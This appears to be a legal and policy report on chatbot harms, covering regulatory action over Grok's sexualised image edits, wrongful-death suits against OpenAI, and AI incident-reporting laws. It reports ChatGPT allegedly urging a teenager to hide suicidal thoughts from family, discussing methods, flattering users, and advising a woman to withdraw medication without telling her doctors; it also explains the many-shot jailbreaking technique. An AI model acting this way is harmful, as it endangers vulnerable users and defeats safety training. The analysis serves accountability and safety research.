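In October, Ofcom repeated that it could not investigate images made inside the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. An edited photograph could therefore fall within the investigation if the Grok account posted it on X, but not if a user made the same edit in the app. xAI restricted the app anyway after talks with Ofcom. In January it blocked images of real people in revealing clothing. Later it stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images there, and barred its companion chatbots from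 sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom is still discussing with xAI how far the Act applies to the app.

Two developments in the autumn strengthened Ofcom's general position. On 30 October a court dismissed challenges by X, Meta and TikTok to its demands for information, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The ruling should make it easier to obtain records for investigations like this one. On 16 November Ofcom announced measures that would require services to ban users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material, and require many services to compare uploads with a database of known illegal images. The measures are expected to apply from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

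Matching would not detect a picture that Grok has just generated. It could stop someone from uploading a known abuse image for Grok to alter, but an ordinary clothed photograph of the same child would probably not be in the database.

### The Digital Services Act and the EU's new ban

The duty to assess and reduce risks under the EU's Digital Services Act covers *systemic risks*, which arise from how a platform works or how people use it on a large scale. The spread of illegal content is one example. A platform first assesses its own risks and reports on them every year. Its safeguards then depend on which parts of the service it includes in the assessment, since it won't plan any for a system it has left out.

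Vergnolle examined the three annual reports X had produced and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. She distinguishes three versions of Grok and argues that X had to assess it either as part of its service or as a related system, even if X regards it as a separate product built by a different company. Her argument is most convincing for the Grok account that posts on X, because its images appear in the same feed as everyone else's posts. It is less convincing for the standalone app, which people can use without seeing X.

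X could not have assessed the editing feature before it existed, but a report written in autumn 2025 or later could have covered "spicy" mode, which had been available since August, and the two scandals that Grok's public replies had already caused that year.

Vergnolle also criticises what the reports do cover. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on X as a "low risk item", on the grounds that the company's controls were managing it. The reports' sections on protecting minors concentrate on keeping children away from unsuitable content, which overlooks the risk to a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else gives to Grok.

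The European Commission's investigation into Grok, which began in January 2026, was still open on 3 December. The Commission fined X €120 million under the same act, but in a separate case that did not concern these images. Vergnolle worries that pressure from the US government will weaken enforcement. She doubts that the Commission will do better with contested subjects such as disinformation if it can't act over images of child abuse, which almost everyone agrees are illegal.

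Outside researchers have had trouble checking X's account of its risks. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the platform. He adds that the problem extends well beyond Grok, so restricting the chatbot would not end it.

In the first week of December 2026, an EU ban on AI *nudification* tools, which make fake nude or sexual images of real people, took effect under the AI Act. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. Because the ban targets the tools, it could reach a standalone app more directly than a platform's duty to assess its risks could. But it came almost a year too late to cover the images of December 2025 and January 2026, so the Commission's case over those images still depends on the Digital Services Act.

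## The wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed him through months of replies. In the incidents described so far, by contrast, a chatbot gave many people the same kind of bad answer, often within days. But other families have since made allegations similar to the Raines', mostly about the same model, GPT-4o, so these cases may also have a common cause.

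### The Raines' complaint and OpenAI's answer

*Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide* (Duffy, 2025) describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood Adam and displaced his family and friends. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. It also allegedly discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. His parents contend that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed.

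*ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a commentary by Orlins, a public defender, cites figures from the complaint. According to these, ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The count of mentions is weaker evidence than it seems, since a reply that offers a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. The flags matter more because they suggest that OpenAI's software detected the danger while the conversations continued.

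According to Orlins, OpenAI removed self-harm in February 2025 from a published list of content that ChatGPT must not engage with. Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to a few hundred a day in April, and the share about self-harm rose tenfold. That fits his parents' account, but he might also have talked to ChatGPT more because his condition was worsening for other reasons. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering can't have contributed to his death, because OpenAI released it two weeks afterward.

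OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI called his use improper and "unforeseeable", and that it cited terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

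OpenAI also accused the family of quoting the chat logs selectively. The logs it submitted are sealed, so outsiders can't check either side's account against them. Both sides' figures could be right, since a chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks like the weakest part of the defence, because OpenAI had built safeguards that direct people in crisis to helplines and so must have expected some users to talk about suicide.

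### From one suit to a coordinated proceeding

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. Batt and Dinçer (2025), who work for an organisation that represents plaintiffs, noted in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* that these suits raised the prospect of a mass tort. On 3 February 2026 a judge in San Francisco granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases. Coordination brings suits before one judge, but each keeps its own facts and claims. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned. It did not address whether any of the claims were justified.

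Five of the first eight cases concern deaths, including those of two minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four rely on *negligence per se*, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can establish carelessness. The law here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

The proceeding was still open in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October and expected them to join the proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October.

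### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The context changes during a conversation, although the model's weights do not. After hundreds of messages, the context consists mostly of what the user and ChatGPT have written, and the model tends to continue in the same manner, as Grok did in hostile threads on X.

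*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) argues that language models treat each turn as a fresh problem and reconstruct their goals from the latest prompt, so a safety goal has no lasting priority over pleasing the user. Models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, the oldest text drops out whether or not it matters, so a disclosure that should make the model cautious can disappear unless a memory feature brings it back. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how quickly this happens.

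Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measured a related effect in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024). They filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a new harmful request. Five such exchanges had no effect on the model Claude 2.0, whereas 256 worked consistently. Leaving out a constant, the probability $P$ of a harmful answer after $n$ exchanges followed a power law:

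$$-\ln P \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but barely changed $\alpha$, so in this model it delays the failure without preventing it. For example, if $C = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ (both invented values), the probability of failure is about 0.005% after one exchange and 37% after 100. Doubling $C$ lowers the probability after 100 exchanges to 14%, but it still reaches 37% after 400.

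The comparison with Adam's conversations is imperfect. An attacker chose all of the invented exchanges, while ChatGPT's earlier replies to Adam included more than 100 referrals to help, by OpenAI's count. Those referrals would have tended to make later replies safer.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tested delusions more directly. Eight models each went through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they offered none. Because all the conversations were the same length, the overall rates do not show whether longer ones are worse. To test that, researchers would have to send the same message at, say, turn 5 and turn 500 and compare the replies.

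A long conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to do harm, even if its failure rate stays constant. If ChatGPT had mishandled 1% of Adam's 377 flagged messages, it would have given about four bad replies without any weakening of its safeguards. To show that the safeguards did weaken, his parents would need evidence that the failure rate itself rose.

OpenAI has estimated how many people such failures could reach. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it put the share of weekly users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, and the share with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. With about 800 million weekly users, these come to

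$$0.0007 \times 800\text{ million} = 560{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.0015 \times 800\text{ million} = 1.2\text{ million}.$$

The estimates depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection methods, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. OpenAI reported at the time that its newest model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a worse score on simulated conversations about self-harm, which suggests that the problem can return with a new model.

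### Product or service

The Raines are suing for wrongful death, negligence and *strict product liability*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Under strict liability a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The doctrine covers products but not services, and OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out.

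The first important ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court distinguished between the app's features and the ideas or expressions in its output, and Garcia could bring a product claim over features such as the lack of age confirmation.

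Lawyers read the ruling differently. National Law Review writes that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says the question remained open. The disagreement is partly about how final the decision was. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling also came from a federal court in Florida, so it doesn't bind the state judges in San Francisco.

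Garcia's distinction between features and expression is easy to apply to missing age checks but harder to apply to sycophancy. Sycophancy is like a feature in that it is a general property of the model, but users encounter it only in the wording of replies. If courts treat it as expression, plaintiffs could lose their main product claim and keep only those about age checks, memory and automatic cut-offs.

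OpenAI is also contesting suits by victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University over ChatGPT's alleged role in it. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October the company asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that it moved to dismiss again in late November, after the plaintiffs amended their claims.

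### Defective design

If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines must still show that it was defective. Under California's two tests, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to justify it. Neither test requires proof of intent, so an unintended training fault can count as a design defect, just as a deliberate choice can.

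The petition for coordination lists the features that the plaintiffs object to, including stored memories of intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations. Most also have benefits. Memory saves people from repeating themselves, and many users like a warm tone. A jury would have to weigh those benefits against harm to a small share of a very large number of users.

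Pointing to a safer alternative usually helps a plaintiff under the second test. The Raines argue that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm. This suggests that blocking was technically possible, although recognising a song lyric is easier than judging someone's state of mind. Ending a conversation abruptly could also leave a distressed person alone. Plaintiffs might do better to argue for something between blocking the conversation and letting it continue, such as handing it to a person or alerting a parent.

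### Warnings

A product can be acceptably designed and still need a warning. Manufacturers generally have a duty to warn of risks they knew or should have known about. According to Duffy, OpenAI raised concerns in August 2024 that users might become dependent on "social relationships" with ChatGPT. That was before Adam began using it. The company publication is evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it was a poor warning to a teenager or his parents, who would have had little reason to read it.

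OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in long conversations only after his death, and said it had learned of it "over time". Internal test results from before April 2025 could show whether it already knew. People harmed after OpenAI's statement of August 2025 have an easier argument, since the statement proves that the company knew by then.

OpenAI can reply that its terms told users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. That warning covers factual errors, not the risk that a chatbot will agree with someone's despair. Plaintiffs must also show that a better warning would probably have changed what happened. In Adam's case, a warning that reached his parents might have done so.

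### Causation

Causation may be the hardest question in the suicide cases. Under California law, the defendant's conduct must generally have been a *substantial factor* in the harm, though it need not be the only cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts therefore do not defeat the claim, but they allow OpenAI to argue that he might have died anyway. By contrast, Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, who was 15, had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death, but this is his own side's account.

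Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss the federal suit. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused his. The ruling was procedural and decided neither question.

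In their suit over Bowen Wan's death, her parents allege that medical advice from ChatGPT harmed her. Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. In November 2025 she learned that she would lose her job, and she feared that the drug was affecting her speech. She died on 12 February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) describes their allegation that ChatGPT planned a rapid withdrawal from the drug, explained away possible signs of seizures and advised her not to tell her doctors.

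Wan's case has unusually specific physical evidence. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a postmortem test found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level. People with epilepsy can die this way while still taking their medication, so the diagnosis alone does not prove the family's case. But low lamotrigine levels make seizures more likely, and the messages show what ChatGPT said as she reduced the dose.

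The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found at least 158 in which Wan expressed concerns about the withdrawal. ChatGPT occasionally told her to consult and trust her doctors but mostly did not, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). This inconsistency made the problem harder to catch in testing than a consistently wrong answer would have been. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical care" and that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available.

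Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. That theory depends less on whether software is a product, but a court would have to decide when health information becomes medical practice. A personal withdrawal schedule seems much closer to practice than a description of side effects does.

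### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it covers a platform that hosts a user's post. It fits ChatGPT's replies poorly because OpenAI's own system generates them. National Law Review describes a Section 230 defence as highly unlikely to succeed. The defence might be stronger where a chatbot merely repeats a user's post or a retrieved page.

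Plaintiffs have recently won even against companies that host other people's content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) describes a California case in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. On 9 June 2026 the judge upheld the verdict, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". Meta said it expected to win on appeal, so the distinction between design and content is still uncertain.

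The First Amendment is a more serious defence for a chatbot's developer. Character Technologies argued in *Garcia* that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. The court allowed the company to raise its users' rights but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was protected speech. The judge in the Meta case similarly found that the First Amendment did not rule out liability for harmful design.

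OpenAI's two defences conflict, because the more it presents a reply as its own expression, the less it can claim that somebody else provided the information. The plaintiffs' case also has a conflict, because they want to attribute the harm to ChatGPT's design, but their most persuasive evidence is ChatGPT's replies.

### Evidence, and postmortems as evidence

A claimant first needs the complete chat logs. Excerpts can show that ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply, but only the full record shows how often it did so, how often it recommended help, and whether its answers got worse over time. To show what OpenAI knew, a claimant also needs internal evaluations, safety flags and records of who approved a launch.

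An anonymous woman's suit shows the value of such records. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces her complaint, which says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged him for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. If that is accurate, the company can't easily argue that nobody could have noticed the danger. In April 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until at least 6 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

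EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* (2026) reports that Wan's family relies on OpenAI's own published findings from October 2025, in which GPT-5 handled emotional reliance and self-harm more safely than GPT-4o. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to ordinary users until 13 February 2026, the day after Wan died. The findings suggest that OpenAI knew of a safer alternative. But they did not cover advice about epilepsy drugs, so the family would still have to show that GPT-5 would have answered her differently.

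Adam's parents could use OpenAI's postmortem on the flattery in the same way. It concerns an update from after his death, but in it OpenAI acknowledges that none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. His parents could cite that as evidence about the versions he used, unless OpenAI shows that it tested those differently.

American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements against it, but they restrict evidence of *subsequent remedial measures*, the improvements a company makes after an injury. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using these measures to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, though it allows them for other purposes, such as showing that a disputed precaution was feasible. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974)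 that the rule does not apply to strict liability.

A postmortem usually contains an account of the failure and a list of improvements. In the coordinated state cases, the plaintiffs could probably use both parts to argue that ChatGPT was defective. In Soelberg's federal case, OpenAI would have a better chance of excluding the improvements. OpenAI would find it harder to exclude the account of the failure in either court, because an explanation is not a remedial measure.

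### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American courts are still considering. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, expressly counts software as a product, however the supplier delivers it, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive merely by calling ChatGPT a service. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books, so European courts may face a version of the question in *Garcia* about whether a claim concerns a chatbot's features or its expression.

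The directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the product's intended users. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. By contrast, a federal court applying New York law dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025 because that law required physical injury, according to Mondaq. This difference could matter to people who survived a delusional episode.

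Once a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose it, if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that either is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

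For claimants in the position of Adam's parents, a disclosure order could cover the tests of long conversations and the records of how OpenAI handled flagged messages. Even if the court presumed a defect, they would still have to prove causation unless the harm was typical of the defect or the rule on complexity applied. OpenAI could respond with the same evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts that it uses in California.

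The directive has been in force since December 2024, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A claimant in a country that misses the deadline generally can't invoke the directive directly against a private company. The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after the deadline, so it doesn't cover GPT-4o as Adam and Wan used it. European claims over similar harm from the same period fall under the older rules, which date from 1985 and do not expressly mention software.

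## What incident-reporting laws require

Incident-reporting laws require developers to disclose certain failures to an authority within days, whether or not anyone sues. Authorities can therefore learn the facts sooner than through lawsuits like those over ChatGPT, which began after people had died and in which the best evidence may stay sealed for years. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws since 2024. The reporting duties took effect after the ChatGPT and Grok incidents of April to July 2025, so OpenAI and xAI would not have broken these laws by not reporting them at the time.

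| Law | Who reports | To whom | Time limit | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | National authorities or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish reports |
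| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | A new state office | 72 hours | No duty to publish each report |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly, from 1 July 2027 | The Office posts the figures |

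### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one of four results. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these are:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
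- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights";
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A serious injury to one person is enough to meet the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", and the word "indirectly" could cover harm that results from the user's own decisions. The rest of the definition is much less clear. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry has widely criticised it because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) had already noted that the threshold for "serious" is difficult to apply uniformly. Two companies could have the same failure and reach different conclusions about whether to report it.

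Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and involves harm that can spread at scale. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. The developer must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

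This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The later deadline applies to both GPT-4o and Grok 3. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of the wrongful-death suits, from ordinary ChatGPT users well before that deadline.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, but that chapter contains the reporting rules. A developer that hasn't signed still has to meet Article 55 in some other way.

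The copy of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives signatories these limits for an initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, "mental and/or physical", for an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or for serious harm to property or the environment.

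The time limit for reporting starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, even without proof.

Suppose a man in Lyon dies by suicide on 1 March, and his sister sends the developer his chat logs on 1 June. If the logs make a causal link reasonably likely, the developer must file an initial report within ten days, by 11 June. It must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, so if it files on 11 June, the first update is due by 9 July. If it finishes its corrective measures on 1 September, the final report is due by 31 October.

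The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the developer's response. The root cause analysis, which can wait until the final report, must describe the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs behind them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. For Grok's "white genocide" replies, xAI would have had to tell the AI Office what the edited instruction said, which it has never told the public.

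Signatories must also keep the information they gather for at least five years. xAI's access logs may expire after 180 days, so someone would have to report an incident early enough for the logs to be saved. Under the Code, developers should also look for incidents in media reports and on social media. This rule is sensible because users were the first to notice Grok's replies in May 2025.

The Code does not require anyone to publish these reports, though signatories may have to publish summaries of separate documents, their safety frameworks and model reports. The Commission issued a template for incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains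 to be seen whether this principle will hold in practice.

### Article 73 and its missing high-risk systems

Article 73 has stricter rules, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, such as software that selects job applicants or operates as a safety component in a machine. A general chatbot could become high-risk if a company offered it for one of the listed purposes, but having many users does not alone make it high-risk.

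The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if it involves a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The first report may be incomplete. The provider must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That rule would matter in a case like Grok's in July 2025, when xAI removed the suspect instructions and restructured the surrounding system within days.

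The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable, but it covers no systems until December 2027 because none is legally high-risk before then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but did not postpone Article 73. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

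The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. Reports of incidents involving a high-risk system generally go to the AI Office if one company develops both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform. Grok on X meets both conditions, so the AI Office would receive its reports if Grok ever counted as high-risk.

The Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents is also late. Article 73 set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus. The draft covers only high-risk systems (European Commission, 2025), so it does not directly help OpenAI and xAI with Article 55.

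### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury;
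- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

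According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. A report must include four items, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, but need not give the incident's cause. The items are the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

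Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. They can't read others' reports, because these are exempt from the state's public-records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. From 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary without company names.

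Under the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, a failure of the controls on who can modify a model could count as a safety incident if it showed a greater risk of critical harm. That provision fits the May 2025 Grok edit more closely than anything in SB 53 does, although critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original version also allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations.

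Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's, including its definition of a reportable incident. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. A report must now contain the same four items as in California, and only the attorney general can enforce the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The final text also has lower fines and no third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version kept the 72-hour limit.

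Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, a requirement that New York dropped. An auditor doesn't have to wait for an incident, and might notice that a developer has no working procedure for recognising one.

The federal government has been trying to curb state AI laws. IAPP describes a White House executive order that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also describes the act as in tension with the administration's wish for one national law. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act more than three months after the order.

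### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243 is the only one of these laws written for conversations like Adam Raine's. It covers *companion chatbots*, systems that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Software used only for customer service or similar business tasks is exempt. ChatGPT plausibly qualifies because it has memory and a warm tone, though OpenAI could argue that people mostly use it for other things.

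Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must also submit a yearly report that describes their protocols and states how many times their chatbot referred users to a crisis service.

The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. OpenAI counts 100 or more referrals in Adam's chats, and all of them could have added to a total that looked reassuring. If a chatbot stopped making referrals in long conversations, the number would fall, and a reader might conclude that fewer users were in crisis. The report also does not have to count dangerous answers or deaths.

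### The definitions applied to four incidents

The following table tests each law's definitions against four incidents. It assumes that each law was fully in force at the time and covered the chatbot's developer, and, for the EU rows, that the people affected were in the EU. The results do not imply that OpenAI or xAI broke any law.

| Law | ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | A death after long conversations | Deciding words |
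|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Not reportable on the known facts | Arguable, but weak | Arguable | Reportable if a causal link is reasonably likely | "Serious harm to a person's health"; "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | "High-risk AI systems" |
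| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Arguable, but weak | "Death or bodily injury"; more than 50 people in a single incident |
| SB 243 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | No report of the death itself | A yearly count of crisis referrals |

The chatbot's flattery would be reportable in the EU if it had seriously harmed even one user's health. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and no known case links an injury to that version alone. Without such an injury, praise for a "soggy cereal cafe" does not count as a serious incident, no matter how many people received similar responses.

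In May 2025, somebody made what xAI called an unauthorised modification to a system prompt. SB 53 covers unauthorised modifications only when they are made to a model's weights and result in death or bodily injury. The incident met neither condition, so extending the law to system prompts would not alone have made it reportable.

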